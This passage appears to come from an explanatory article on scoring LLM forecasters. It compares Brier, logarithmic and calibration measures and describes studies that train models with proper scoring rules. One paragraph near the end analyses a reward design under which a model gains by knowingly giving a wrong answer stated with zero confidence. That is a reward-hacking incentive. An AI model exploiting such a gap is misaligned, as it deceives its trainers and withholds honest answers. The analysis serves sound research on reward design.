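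CVaR would reverse this ranking without detecting the skill. If the second forecaster gets 0.15 by giving 82% to the likelier side, its CVaR at the 90% level is about 0.73, while the first forecaster's is 0.25. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% to all 100 questions would also score 0.25. The mean logarithmic scores are nearly equal, at 0.347 for the first forecaster and 0.338 for the second. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together. *ForecastBench-Sim* scores its tail questions separately on a logarithmic scale, so the common questions don't outweigh them.

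Calibration is also an incomplete measure of a forecast's usefulness. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals meet to elect a pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. One who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the winner, and 0.5% to everyone else is less well calibrated but more useful. The second forecaster's logarithmic loss is 43% lower than the first's, but the Brier score is only 14% lower.

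Chen and colleagues give a real example in their forecasts of the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics, which Francis Halzen won. Of ten forecasters, including a prediction market, only their system listed Halzen, at about 1% in one of three runs. Raising his probability from 0 to 1% lowers the squared error on him only from 1 to 0.98. The system's total Brier score was 1.13, worse than the 1.06 of Claude Fable 5.1, which hadn't listed him, and worse than the 1.00 for naming nobody. Listing Halzen could have been a lucky guess, so a single prize can't show skill at finding outsiders, but such skill would barely improve the Brier score.

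It is also hard to judge a forecaster's skill from an average Brier score. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models without web access on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions settled after mid-2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for forecasting the same base rate on every question. Li and colleagues call this improvement practically marginal. But *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that even a perfect forecaster may score only slightly better than the base rate, because most of the score can be due to chance. If half of a set of events have a 2% chance and half an 8% chance, knowing which is which improves the score only from 0.0475 to 0.0466. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no estimate of the best achievable score.

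### Training on a scoring rule

Researchers now use these scores to train language models as well as test them. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model using the negative Brier score as its reward. All proper scores, including the Brier score, reward honest probabilities.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* by training the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 resolved news questions with each of five proper scores. Two of the scores, from the "beta" family, put extra weight on a chosen range of probabilities. The table shows the results on 965 new questions, and lower is better in every column.

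| Score used in training | Logarithmic loss | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.513 | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta, weighted towards low probabilities | 0.522 | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta, weighted towards 50% | 0.554 | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Training on each of the scores helped, but training on the one that concentrates on forecasts near 50% helped least. The difference between the logarithmic and Brier versions is less certain. When Turtel and colleagues repeated both three times, the logarithmic version had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651) than the Brier version (0.1662), but the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. The difference was clearer in a statistical model of the errors, where the Brier version's forecasts contained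 more information about the outcomes and the logarithmic version's were less biased and less erratic.

The logarithmic and Brier scores train a model differently because they correct different mistakes most strongly. During training, the model answers each question several times and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the average. Suppose an event happens. An answer of 10% then beats an answer of 1% by 2.30 on the logarithmic score and by 0.17 on the Brier score. An answer of 59% beats one of 50% by 0.17 and 0.08. The first difference is therefore 14 times as large as the second on the logarithmic score, but only twice as large on the Brier score. Turtel and colleagues limited probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which removes any correction beyond that range. They also compared the models only by averages, so it is unknown which score leads to the fewest disastrous forecasts.

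The logarithmic score's severity can backfire when training also rewards correct answers, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, minus a penalty for the confidence it states. With the Brier score as the penalty, an answer with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, so a likelier answer is always better. With the logarithmic score, the average reward is

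$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and about 65%. A model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right would therefore earn more by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

These training rewards all score the probability a model gives to an answer or a yes-or-no event. Even the logarithmic score, used this way, does not penalize a model for putting the 90% quantile of an epidemic at a million cases instead of ten thousand. Merrill and colleagues expect that training on such rewards will not correct models' overestimates of growth and may worsen them. Testing this would require training one copy of a model on yes-or-no questions and another on full distributions, then comparing their forecasts of growth that stops.
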